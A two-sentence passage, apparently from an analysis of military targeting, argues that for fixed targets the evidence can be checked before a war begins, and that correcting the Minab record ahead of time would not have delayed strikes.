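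For fixed targets, staff can avoid much of the conflict between speed and checking by checking the evidence before a war begins. Correcting the Minab record in the years before the war would not have delayed any strikes.
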